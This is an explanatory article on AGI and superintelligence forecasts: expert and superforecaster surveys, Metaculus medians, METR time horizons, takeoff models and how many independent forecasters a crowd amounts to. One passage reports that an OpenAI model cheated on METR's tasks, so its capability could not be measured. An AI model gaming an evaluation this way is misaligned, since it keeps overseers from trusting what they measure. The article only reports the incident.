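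Experts have made some of the worst mistakes. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences. According to Todd, their median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved math problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI presented an AI-generated proof for one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, about 28 years before that date. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

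The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a similar miss on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. In late 2025, the median expert on its LEAP panel expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader of the post noted that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved only one each, but together they had solved three different problems.

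One group of forecasters underestimated AI progress much less than the tournament's participants did. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts with the best scores at the end of that year. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were also about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks. Their one large miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where they expected 62% and AI reached 82%. They also underestimated scores on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, forecasting 60% when the result was 72.6% (Epoch AI first reported 66.3% and later corrected it). However, a one-year forecast is easier than a three-year one, and people who answer a survey about AI benchmarks probably follow them closely.

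An earlier Metaculus tournament on AI progress also showed no overall bias. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, checked how much probability the community had put below each actual result. If a crowd underestimates progress as often as it overestimates it, and by similar amounts, those percentages should be spread evenly between 0 and 100. A statistical test didn't detect a departure from an even spread. So forecasters don't underestimate AI progress consistently enough for a reader to correct for it by subtracting a few years from every forecast.

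The sceptics' record looks better on the economy. Most forecasters expected no large effects on growth or employment by now, and there haven't been any. But superforecasters were too cautious about the AI industry. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Overall, the superforecasters' dates are less trustworthy for AI passing tests than for AI transforming the economy, although it is still early to judge their forecasts about the economy.

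### What will 2030 settle?

The next large batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. The economic questions cover US spending on computer research and development, the share of US output that comes from software and information services, and how many people are in the labour force in the OECD's mostly rich member countries. The climate questions cover global temperature, the cost of green hydrogen, carbon capture, and the share of electricity from solar and wind. Others cover nuclear weapons and major epidemics. Both groups expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by 2030.

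One of the two questions about AGI is whether Bostrom will have affirmed that it exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the five AI experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 0.99 to 0.91, or about 1.09 to one. The superforecasters also gave AI a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and the experts 0.35%, so the result will barely distinguish between them if no catastrophe happens.

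The other AGI question is the date of the first advanced AI. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the superforecasters' 90% interval began in 2035 and the AI experts' in 2029. A system that qualified in 2030 would fall well outside the superforecasters' interval and just inside the experts'.

Advanced AI has to pass four tests, and current models have met some of them:

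| Test | Where AI stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Answering questions across many fields of expertise | Met, judging by MMLU scores |
| Interview-level programming problems from APPS | Very probably met, but few companies still report scores |
| Learning *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play | Not shown, though recent models do well on unfamiliar games |
| Reliably passing a two-hour adversarial Turing test | Not shown |

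The XPT's tests don't include the model car from Metaculus's strong question, so a single piece of software could pass all four.

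## What have superforecaster teams and expert panels said since?

Since the 2022 tournament, selected groups of forecasters have predicted AGI at dates from about 2040 to the late 2050s, and superforecasters no longer expect it later than experts do. The earlier dates come from Samotsvety, a small team with a strong forecasting record, and the later ones from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public.

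### Samotsvety

Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland started Samotsvety as a team on INFER, a forecasting site, and later invited people with excellent records on other platforms. Some members are also superforecasters. In 2022, 11 of them gave AGI a 32% chance of arriving by late 2042 and a 73% chance by 2100. Their individual forecasts for 2042 ranged from 10% to 70%.

By AGI, Samotsvety meant AI that transforms the world as much as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour. The XPT's follow-up survey used nearly the same definition at about the same time, and its 78 superforecasters gave AGI only a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. Evidently, people with good forecasting records can still disagree about AGI. Most of Samotsvety's members had read or skimmed a long report on AI risk, which the team discussed over several weekly meetings, so they had probably thought harder about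 the question than most survey respondents.

Some members had joined through friends, which tilted the team toward effective altruism. That doesn't seem to have affected the forecasts much, since the five members who hadn't been heavily involved in the movement before joining gave a 26% chance of AGI within 20 years and 77% by 2100.

In January 2023, eight members forecast again at the request of Epoch AI. These are the lowest, average and highest answers in *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*:

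| | Lowest or earliest | Average | Highest or latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2030 | 20% | 31% | 40% |
| AGI by 2050 | 44% | 63% | 75% |
| AGI by 2100 | 67% | 81% | 93% |
| Median date | 2034 | 2041 | 2060 |

Six of the eight median dates fall between 2034 and 2039. The other two, 2050 and 2060, pull the average to 2041.

This time AGI meant a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against people who know more than 95% of the population does and can consult experts. To pass, it would have to convince at least half the judges that it was more human than at least a third of the real humans. The team told its members to follow the spirit of this definition, because judges might still be able to tell that a system was an AI long after it had become very capable and valuable.

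If we spread the probability evenly between 2030 and 2050, the new figures give about a 50% chance by late 2042, up from 32% in the forecast a few months earlier. The team said its estimate rose because members had had more time to think, including about whether they were hearing a biased selection of arguments, and had spent a lot of time using the latest AI systems. It also cited Microsoft's negotiations to invest billions more in OpenAI.

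They had also come to rely less on rules that ignore how AI works. One of these, Laplace's law, estimates the chance of a first success from the number of failures so far. After n years without AGI, the chance of getting it within the next k years is

k / (n + k + 1)

If we count from 1956, when AI research got its name, 67 years had passed without AGI by January 2023. The chance of AGI by 2050 is then 27/95, or 28%, less than half of Samotsvety's average. Some members still gave such rules substantial weight, but the team now relied more on thinking through how AI would progress year by year and what might interrupt it. For example, it thought AGI by 2030 was roughly 20% more likely if China didn't blockade or invade Taiwan.

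The change of definition may also explain some of the rise, because a machine could well pass a Turing test before it could replace all human labour. The team didn't list the change as a reason.

Samotsvety warned that its track record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolve within 12 months. That warning looks more serious now that the XPT has found no link between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk. Samotsvety also noted that members who find AI important may have been more likely to take part, which could have made both sets of dates too early. A change in membership probably doesn't explain the rise, because nearly the same people took part both times. Samotsvety doesn't appear to have published a joint date since, and its numbers predate GPT-4.

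### A small test in 2025

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey of ten superforecasters and eight experts, who had previously done AI research or forecast AI progress. Both groups estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029.

The survey measured progress by "effective compute", which combines larger training runs with better algorithms. If a developer uses twice the computing power, and its new algorithms need only half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. The pace of progress would count as tripled if effective compute grew as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 through 2023.

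The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups then forecast again, assuming that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median barely changed, rising to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. So the superforecasters had probably doubted that AI would become that good in time, but largely agreed with the experts about how much it would then speed up research.

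They still disagreed about what would happen to society. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a tenfold acceleration didn't close the gap. The experts generally took the acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while some superforecasters didn't, and many expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent such sudden changes. There were too few participants for the exact figures to mean much, but the 2023 adversarial collaboration found a similar divide over how quickly AI would change the world.

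### LEAP's date for AGI

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP as a series of monthly surveys. The panel began with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts are computer scientists, economists, and people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy.

The eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A footnote in the summary describes the harder target of beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The forecasts presumably refer to the full definition, but a reader who saw only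 the footnote would expect a later date.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047.

It would be a mistake to report these as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. The dates leave out every future in which AGI hasn't arrived by 2100, and adding those futures back makes the median later. The chance of AGI by any year is the chance that it arrives before 2100 at all, multiplied by the chance that it arrives by that year if it does:

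| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057 or 2058, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 62.5% = 50%). If the superforecasters' dates are spread the same way, their overall median is about 2055. Both figures are rough, because the person with the median probability may not be the person with the median date. A panelist who gives AGI only a 30% chance this century has no overall median before 2100.

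Panelists also had to forecast a vote. Someone who expects the technology in 2040 might think that convincing half of a panel that it covers every occupation would take a few more years. The vote is also hypothetical, because the institute plans to run LEAP only through 2028. If it took place, the panelists would be judging their own forecasts, and those who had predicted a late date would have a reason to vote No.

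LEAP's overall median is more than 25 years later than Metaculus's November 2030 for strong AGI, even though LEAP's definition doesn't require a robot. The words "every occupation" probably account for part of that gap, since they produced much later dates than "every task" in the AI Impacts survey. LEAP also requires the system to be commercially available, which rules out a model that a company uses only internally.

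### Did the superforecasters catch up with the experts?

Superforecasters in the XPT expected advanced AI 14 years later than the experts did, while those in LEAP expect AGI three years earlier than the experts do. The two projects defined the event differently and recruited different people, so changes of mind may not explain all of the reversal.

The XPT's question about Nick Bostrom is probably the closest match to LEAP's, because both are about when people will judge that AGI exists. In 2022, the XPT's superforecasters put the chance by 2050 at 20.5%. LEAP's superforecasters put it at about 44%, again assuming that their dates are as spread out as the experts'. The experts' figure fell slightly, from 45.5% to 40%.

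The small fall among experts may be due to how the two projects recruited them. The XPT relied on volunteers, many from circles worried about AI, while LEAP sought out prominent people in several professions. The mix of professions seems to matter little. When the institute compared professional groups within LEAP on its early questions, 32 of the 408 comparisons were statistically significant, and about 20 would be expected by chance.

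LEAP is also a cleaner test of whether people changed their minds, because 264 experts and superforecasters answered the same question in summer 2025 and in spring 2026. The question was how important AI will be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
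|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters halved in nine months, and new members can't have caused it. The averages moved even though 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer. Another 15% rose by more than one level, and 11% fell by more than one level. But the most common answer among superforecasters changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

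### Forecasts of eight-hour tasks

The same survey asked when AI would succeed at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, with 80% reliability. Superforecasters were again more optimistic than experts:

| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI to reach eight hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest tasks by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |

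These forecasts use a measure called the time horizon, which METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and records their times. It then fits a curve for each AI showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 80%. Task length measures how difficult a task is for people, so an AI with an eight-hour horizon may finish an eight-hour task much faster.

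The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before it closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. This already exceeded the public's end-of-year forecast and was about 20 minutes short of those from the experts and superforecasters.

METR's original chart showed the length of tasks AI can complete doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, it would rise from 3.1 hours to eight in about five and a half months, reaching eight by late October 2026. Todd, a LEAP panelist, had forecast six hours for the end of the year and wrote in October that this seemed on track.

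It's hard to say whether AI has reached eight hours, because the test can't reliably measure the best models. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. In June, METR couldn't give a firm figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. These are presumably horizons at 50% reliability, so none of them can be compared with the LEAP forecasts.

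In November, METR published a new version with much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities relevant to AI research as increasingly hard to measure. Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models do worse when a task calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

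Time horizons are uncertain even without cheating. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to account for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The May figure could then be anywhere from 1.3 to 7.1 hours. The forecast would still resolve on METR's published number, although that number is only a rough measure of what the model can do.

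Real work is also messier than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons estimated from other benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR cautions that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs. Its tasks are mostly in software, have clear measures of success, and need little of the background knowledge people build up in a job.

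LEAP's panelists seem to have allowed for this. The experts expect AGI 20 years after AI can do eight-hour software tasks, and the superforecasters expect it 19 years after. If AI reaches that point around the end of 2026 and the experts are right about the 20 years, their conditional date moves only from 2050 to about 2047. But forecasters who underestimated the pace of software progress may also be underestimating the pace of other progress toward AGI.

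The panel's other results give some reason to suspect that. In LEAP's first surveys, in 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Spread evenly over the years, that 60% would imply only about a 5% chance of a solution as early as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. AI adoption was also faster than expected, though by a smaller margin. Most forecasters thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the actual figure as 5.7%.

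### The disputed scenario question

LEAP's most criticised result is the 23% for "rapid" AI progress by 2030. This is the share of the panel's votes that "rapid" was predicted to receive, but the institute first reported it as a probability and corrected the error in late 2025. Nobody can work out probabilities from the original answers, because panelists with very different expectations can enter the same number. One panelist might see a 51% chance of an explosion in AI progress so clear that everyone would vote "rapid", and a 49% chance of no progress, in which case nobody would. Her expected share is 51%, but the most likely share is 100%, and she could reasonably enter either. Another panelist who is certain that 51 out of 100 panelists will choose "rapid" would also enter 51%. A co-author of the report defended the format because it lets the institute reward accurate answers to a question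 with no objective measure. That is a fair reason to ask about votes, but it doesn't justify reading the answers as probabilities.

Another complaint was that panelists who expected less progress than the "slow" scenario had no lower option. In that scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots in some modern homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher. The institute replied that panelists choose the best match, so "slow" also covers anything slower, and agreed to say so when presenting the results. Some panelists had the opposite objection, that the slow scenario had already happened. People who disagree this much about what AI can do today may mean different things by the same answer.

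The AGI question in the eighth survey avoids the first problem because panelists estimate the probability that a majority will agree. The answers still depend on how strictly panelists read "every occupation".

In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment, the company that runs superforecasters' work commercially, also objects to one of the institute's summaries. It disputes the word "bullish" for superforecasters' views on when AI will beat them at forecasting, and argues that the full report is more nuanced than the blog post. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the question, but its advice to read the full report is sound, given what happened with the 23% figure.

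### Later surveys

LEAP's ninth and tenth surveys covered what would follow if progress by 2030 were slow or rapid, so their results depend on the same disputed scenarios. Neither survey gave a new date for AGI.

The ninth, which the institute ran in May and June 2026, suggests that superforecasters are no longer consistently less worried than experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, while the median expert gave 62%. This event is far milder than the catastrophes in the XPT, so the old disagreement about extinction may well remain. For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100, the median expert gave 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

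In the tenth survey, experts expected only moderate economic effects even from rapid progress, a scenario in which AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a median forecast under this scenario of 5% growth in advanced economies in 2050, compared with about 2% a year recently. The median expert saw a one-in-ten chance that growth would be at least 10%. The survey closed on 7 July, two months before the Navier–Stokes proof and the release of GPT-6 Astra.

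## How long do forecasters expect between AGI and superintelligence?

Metaculus forecasters expect the first superintelligent AI to arrive a little over two years after the first weak AGI. Their median forecast for the gap was 28.1 months at the latest reading in the second half of 2026 (question 9062, 357 forecasters). The quartiles were 8.45 months and 117 months, or nearly ten years.

Superintelligence usually means AI far beyond the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. In the test set by the Metaculus user casens, who wrote the question in December 2021, the AI only has to match the best humans, but at every task people could do in 2021, including physical ones. The examples include professional sport, cooking, psychotherapy, original art and discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. The AI can design separate robots for different tasks, such as one to play football and another to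 perform brain surgery, and it has up to seven days to learn or invent any skill it lacks.

The Metaculus question may be hard to resolve because it needs dates for both weak AGI and superintelligence. In *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, Grilo (2025) offered to bet $10,000 that the question would not resolve by the end of 2028. A commenter replied that even if superintelligence arrived, people might still disagree about when weak AGI had arrived, leaving the number of months between them unclear. Grilo answered that nobody would pay in that case. The commenter's worry is reasonable, since nobody has yet run the weak AGI question's four tests on one system.

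The crowd's answer has moved much less than its AGI dates:

| When read | Median wait in months | Quartiles | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 41 | – | – |
| March 2023 | 42.6 | – | – |
| November 2024 | 42.2 | 12.1 to 141.6 | 283 |
| July 2025 | 29.9 | 8.2 to 120 | 320 |
| Late October 2025 | 32.8 | 9.5 to 135 | 332 |
| July–October 2026 | 28.1 | 8.5 to 117 | 357 |

The 2022 figure comes from a Scott Alexander post quoted in Scene Wiki's *Superintelligence*, and the 2023 figure from a comment on Leong's post. The only large change was a fall between the November 2024 and July 2025 copies of casens's page, a period in which 37 people joined. If no earlier forecaster had updated, those 37 would have held about two-thirds of the weight, so the fall may be due more to the change in forecasters than to developments in AI.

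### Other questions about the same interval

Metaculus has a companion question by Matthew Barnett, opened in May 2020, on the time between weak AGI and a superintelligent "oracle", an AI that answers questions instead of acting in the world. In late October 2025, the median forecast was 22.4 months, with quartiles of 5 and 159 months. Metaculus doesn't appear to have a question on the time from strong AGI to superintelligence.

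Manifold's play-money market *When will a fast take-off scenario occur* defines a fast takeoff as superintelligence within six months of the first AGI, with major disruption in the same six months. In February 2026, traders gave this a 20% chance of happening before 2030. Only about 20 people had traded, and they still gave a 1.3% chance to a fast takeoff before 2025, more than a year after that deadline had passed. An AI's solution to a long-standing mathematics problem would count as major disruption, so that requirement is easier to meet than it sounds. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof would probably qualify if experts agreed that the model behind it was an AGI.

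A second market on Manifold depends on two monthly polls of the site's users, one asking whether weak AGI exists and the other whether weak superintelligence does. Neither poll defines its term, except that the system doesn't have to do physical work. The market resolves Yes if the superintelligence poll gets a majority of yes votes before the AGI poll does, or no more than six months after. Traders are therefore betting on how quickly users go from saying AGI exists to saying superintelligence does, and users could change their answers without any change in AI.

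### Does superintelligence come before strong AGI?

Adding 28.1 months to the weak AGI median of September 2027 puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the strong AGI median of November 2030. This order looks impossible, because an AI that matches the best humans at everything should be able to pass the exam and assemble the model car that strong AGI requires.

The mismatch has been there for years, and it used to be larger:

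| When read | Months between the weak and strong medians | Median months from weak AGI to superintelligence | Shortfall in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | 69 | 42.6 | 26 |
| Late 2024 | 61 | 42.2 | 19 |
| Late October 2025 | 68 | 32.8 | 35 |
| July–October 2026 | 38 | 28.1 | 10 |

Christopher King pointed out the inconsistency in a 2023 comment on Leong's post. Another reader attributed it to a "difference in criteria", and King replied that the criteria still imply a longer wait for superintelligence than for strong AGI. In the forum discussion *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice*, someone else was puzzled by an 11-year gap between weak and strong AGI when superintelligence was expected to follow AGI after about ten months. The ten-month figure doesn't match question 9062 and may come from the oracle question. Someone replied that people had noticed the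 inconsistency at least twice before and that it remained.

King's logic holds in any single future, but it doesn't hold for medians. Suppose there are only three ways things could go, all equally likely, and superintelligence arrives exactly one year after strong AGI in each of them:

| | Weak AGI | Strong AGI | Superintelligence | Years from weak AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
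| Slow robotics | 2027 | 2032 | 2033 | 6 |
| Fast progress | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2 |
| Late start | 2035 | 2036 | 2037 | 2 |
| Median | 2028 | 2032 | 2033 | 2 |

The median forecast is 2028 for weak AGI, 2032 for strong AGI and 2033 for superintelligence. The median wait for superintelligence is two years, but adding that to the weak AGI median gives 2030, which is too early because superintelligence never comes before strong AGI.

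How much of the real mismatch this explains depends on whether an early weak AGI goes with a short wait. If the two are unrelated, a rough calculation from the 2026 quartiles puts the median date of superintelligence in early 2032, more than a year after strong AGI, because both forecasts have long tails of late outcomes that push back the median of their sum. If they are perfectly linked, so that an earlier weak AGI always means a shorter wait, the medians can simply be added, and the median date is January 2030. The link is presumably somewhere in between, since rapid progress would both bring weak AGI forward and shorten the wait. With a moderate link, superintelligence probably still comes after strong AGI, and the 2026 forecasts can all be right.

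The October 2025 forecasts are harder to reconcile this way. Even if the wait were independent of the date of weak AGI, the same calculation puts superintelligence in late 2033, only a few months after the median for strong AGI, June 2033. Any substantial link would again put superintelligence before strong AGI, so something else must have been wrong.

Forecasts for the oracle question suggest that robotics probably isn't the main reason for the gap between weak and strong AGI, even though only the strong question requires a robot. In late October 2025, forecasters expected a full superintelligence only about ten months later than an oracle, according to casens's page, while the gap between weak and strong AGI was 68 months. Superintelligence requires much better robots than strong AGI does, good enough to beat professional athletes. If forecasters thought robots would hold AI back for years,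 they should have expected a much longer wait for superintelligence than for an oracle.

A lenient reading of the criteria might help explain this, since an AI that could design a football-playing robot within a week might count before anyone had built the robot, whereas the model car normally has to be assembled. More likely, many people based their answers on the word "superintelligent" and forgot about the sport and cooking requirements. Respondents to the XPT's follow-up survey seem to have done much the same with the label "transformative AI".

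Delays in testing and announcing results could also contribute. Leong noted that the AGI dates refer to when a system is publicly known, not when it first exists, while question 9062 is about when a superintelligence is created. A secret superintelligence could therefore exist before anyone settled the strong question. That might account for ten months, but is unlikely to account for the 35 months of October 2025, because once a superintelligence was public, the strong question's committee could declare that it qualified without waiting for it to assemble a model Ferrari.

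The remaining explanation is that different people answer each question. Question 9062 has 357 forecasters, and the strong question has about 1,900. People who choose to forecast the arrival of superintelligence may well expect faster progress than other forecasters, and some may have revised their AGI dates without updating their forecast of the interval. Testing this explanation would require the individual forecasts of people who answered all three questions. Together with careless reading of the criteria, it seems the best explanation for the large mismatches before 2026.

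### Why is the range so wide?

The upper quartile of the forecast time between AGI and superintelligence is 14 times the lower quartile. In the July 2025 copy of casens's page, forecasters gave a 1.2% chance that the gap would be less than a day and a 12.1% chance that it would be more than 50 years.

The expected gap depends largely on whether AI that helps with AI research improves at an accelerating rate or is slowed by increasingly hard problems. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation of AI progress by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Halstead and others, includes two opposing effects. Ideas become harder to find, so each improvement takes more research than the last. But the AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, also improves, so each experiment yields more.

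A small change in how long each doubling of ability takes relative to the one before greatly changes the time to superintelligence. Suppose superintelligence is ten doublings away and the first takes a year. All ten take about four and a half years if each takes 80% as long as the one before, ten years if each takes a year, and about 33 years if each takes 25% longer than the one before. Nobody has measured this ratio for an AI that does its own research, so a careful forecaster has to spread probability over all these cases.

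Forecasters at the short end assume that the feedback is strong and starts early. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated 1 to 12 months between AI that can do nearly all mental work as well as a professional and AI that does it far better. According to Scene Wiki, he reasoned that the efficiency of AI software was already doubling about once a year, and that AGI would increase the effort going into software improvements more than tenfold. However, he starts counting much later than Metaculus does, since a system could pass the weak question's four tests and still be a poor researcher.

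Eliezer Yudkowsky expects an even more sudden change. He compares self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron releases 0.999 others on average and explodes if it releases 1.001. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, answers that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it, so progress should speed up over years. Christiano's argument has held up better so far, because AI has been speeding up programming for some time without an intelligence explosion. But he also expects runaway growth eventually, so his argument doesn't rule out a fast final stage.

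Forecasters who expect a long gap between AGI and superintelligence may assume that ideas run out faster than AI improves, that experiments need more computing power than anyone can build quickly, or that robots lag far behind software. A ban or a war could also lengthen the gap by decades.

### A takeoff forecast from the same year

The AI Futures Project's 2026 updates are among the most detailed forecasts of a takeoff. They forecast the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence. The Automated Coder is an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Superintelligence is an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice as large as their lead over the median professional, at virtually all mental tasks.

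Lifland's published probabilities, from December 2025, are very close to those of the Metaculus crowd. The Metaculus figures below are rough estimates from the 2026 quartiles:

| | Metaculus question 9062 | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start | One system passes the four weak AGI tests | AI replaces a company's programmers |
| End | AI matches the best humans at every task, including physical ones | AI far surpasses the best humans at mental tasks |
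| Chance of a wait under one year | about 30% | 30% |
| Chance of a wait under three years | a little over 50% | 60% |

The agreement is partly a coincidence, because the two intervals start and end at different milestones. Apart from the physical tasks, Metaculus's definition of superintelligence is closer to an earlier milestone in the project's model, an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks. The starting milestones probably also have different dates. In spring 2026, Metaculus's median for weak AGI was April 2028, while Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030.

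In a later update, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers at AI companies about 2 times as fast, and that the Automated Coder would make them about 20 times as fast. He expected the gain over normal speed (the multiple minus 1) to double every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 would take a little over four doublings, or 21 months. The starting figure is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at 4 times in April, whereas a METR study had found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times. METR considered its result too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

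The same update made very fast takeoffs less likely, because the model now includes the time a company needs to train a new AI before it benefits from better software. Halstead also gave a 25% chance that unforeseen bottlenecks would add a total of at least six months to the time between the Automated Coder and the AI that matches top experts. He thought a takeoff of more than five years would be quite unlikely once AI also sped up the design and production of chips. Metaculus forecasters give much more weight to long waits, but they have to allow for governments slowing AI down, whereas the AI Futures Project now forecasts what would happen if progress went as fast as technically feasible.

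## Do these forecasts give independent evidence?

AGI forecasts from different sources give much less independent evidence than the number of sources or forecasters suggests. According to Hadshar, surveys of AI researchers from 2016, 2019 and 2022 gave median dates for human-level AI of 2061, 2060 and 2059, and the XPT's superforecasters in 2022 gave 2060 for advanced AI. The next AI Impacts survey, in October 2023, gave 2047. The earlier agreement was weaker support for 2060 than it looked, because the three surveys had questioned researchers from much the same conferences and at least one XPT team had read the 2022 survey.

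Averaging forecasts cancels out errors in opposite directions but not errors in the same direction. Another forecast therefore adds less evidence the more its errors resemble those of the others.

### The effective number of forecasters

Imagine n forecasters who are right on average but whose individual errors have a variance of σ² (the average squared error). The correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average forecast's error is

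σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The average of k independent forecasters would have a variance of σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasters who would be as accurate as the whole crowd:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

*The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) derives the formula this way and notes that the result can never exceed 1/ρ, no matter how many people join. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) finds the same limit for experts who give probabilities. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, called such limits "remarkably low".

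| Forecasters | Effective number if ρ = 0.05 | If ρ = 0.1 | If ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,900 | 19.8 | 10.0 | 3.3 |

The 1,900 people on Metaculus's strong AGI question would count as about 20 independent forecasters if their errors had a pairwise correlation of 0.05, and as about three if it were 0.3. Most of the benefit comes from the first hundred people. Metaculus's heavy weighting of recent forecasts is therefore less of a problem than it seems, because even the newest 60 people would count as about 15 independent forecasters at the lower correlation and about three at the higher one.

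Forecasters' errors are correlated when part of the error is the same for everyone. For example, all the forecasters might make the same wrong assumption about robots, which typically puts them off by five years, and each might add a personal error of about ten years. The correlation is then 25 / (25 + 100) = 0.2. Averaging 1,900 forecasts shrinks the personal errors to about three months but leaves the shared five-year error, so the crowd is only as accurate as five independent forecasters.

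Nobody can measure the correlation between AGI forecasters' errors until AGI arrives and the errors are known. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human crowds on other questions. If that range held for AGI, the crowd would give only as much evidence as three to ten independent forecasters. The correlation could well be higher for AGI, since most forecasters rely on the same few trends and have never had feedback on a question like this.

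The formula also applies to whole sources. Five equally accurate sources would count as 2.3 independent ones if their errors had a correlation of 0.3, and as 1.2 if the correlation were 0.8. Someone who already has several forecasts from similar people would learn more from one very different source than from another similar one.

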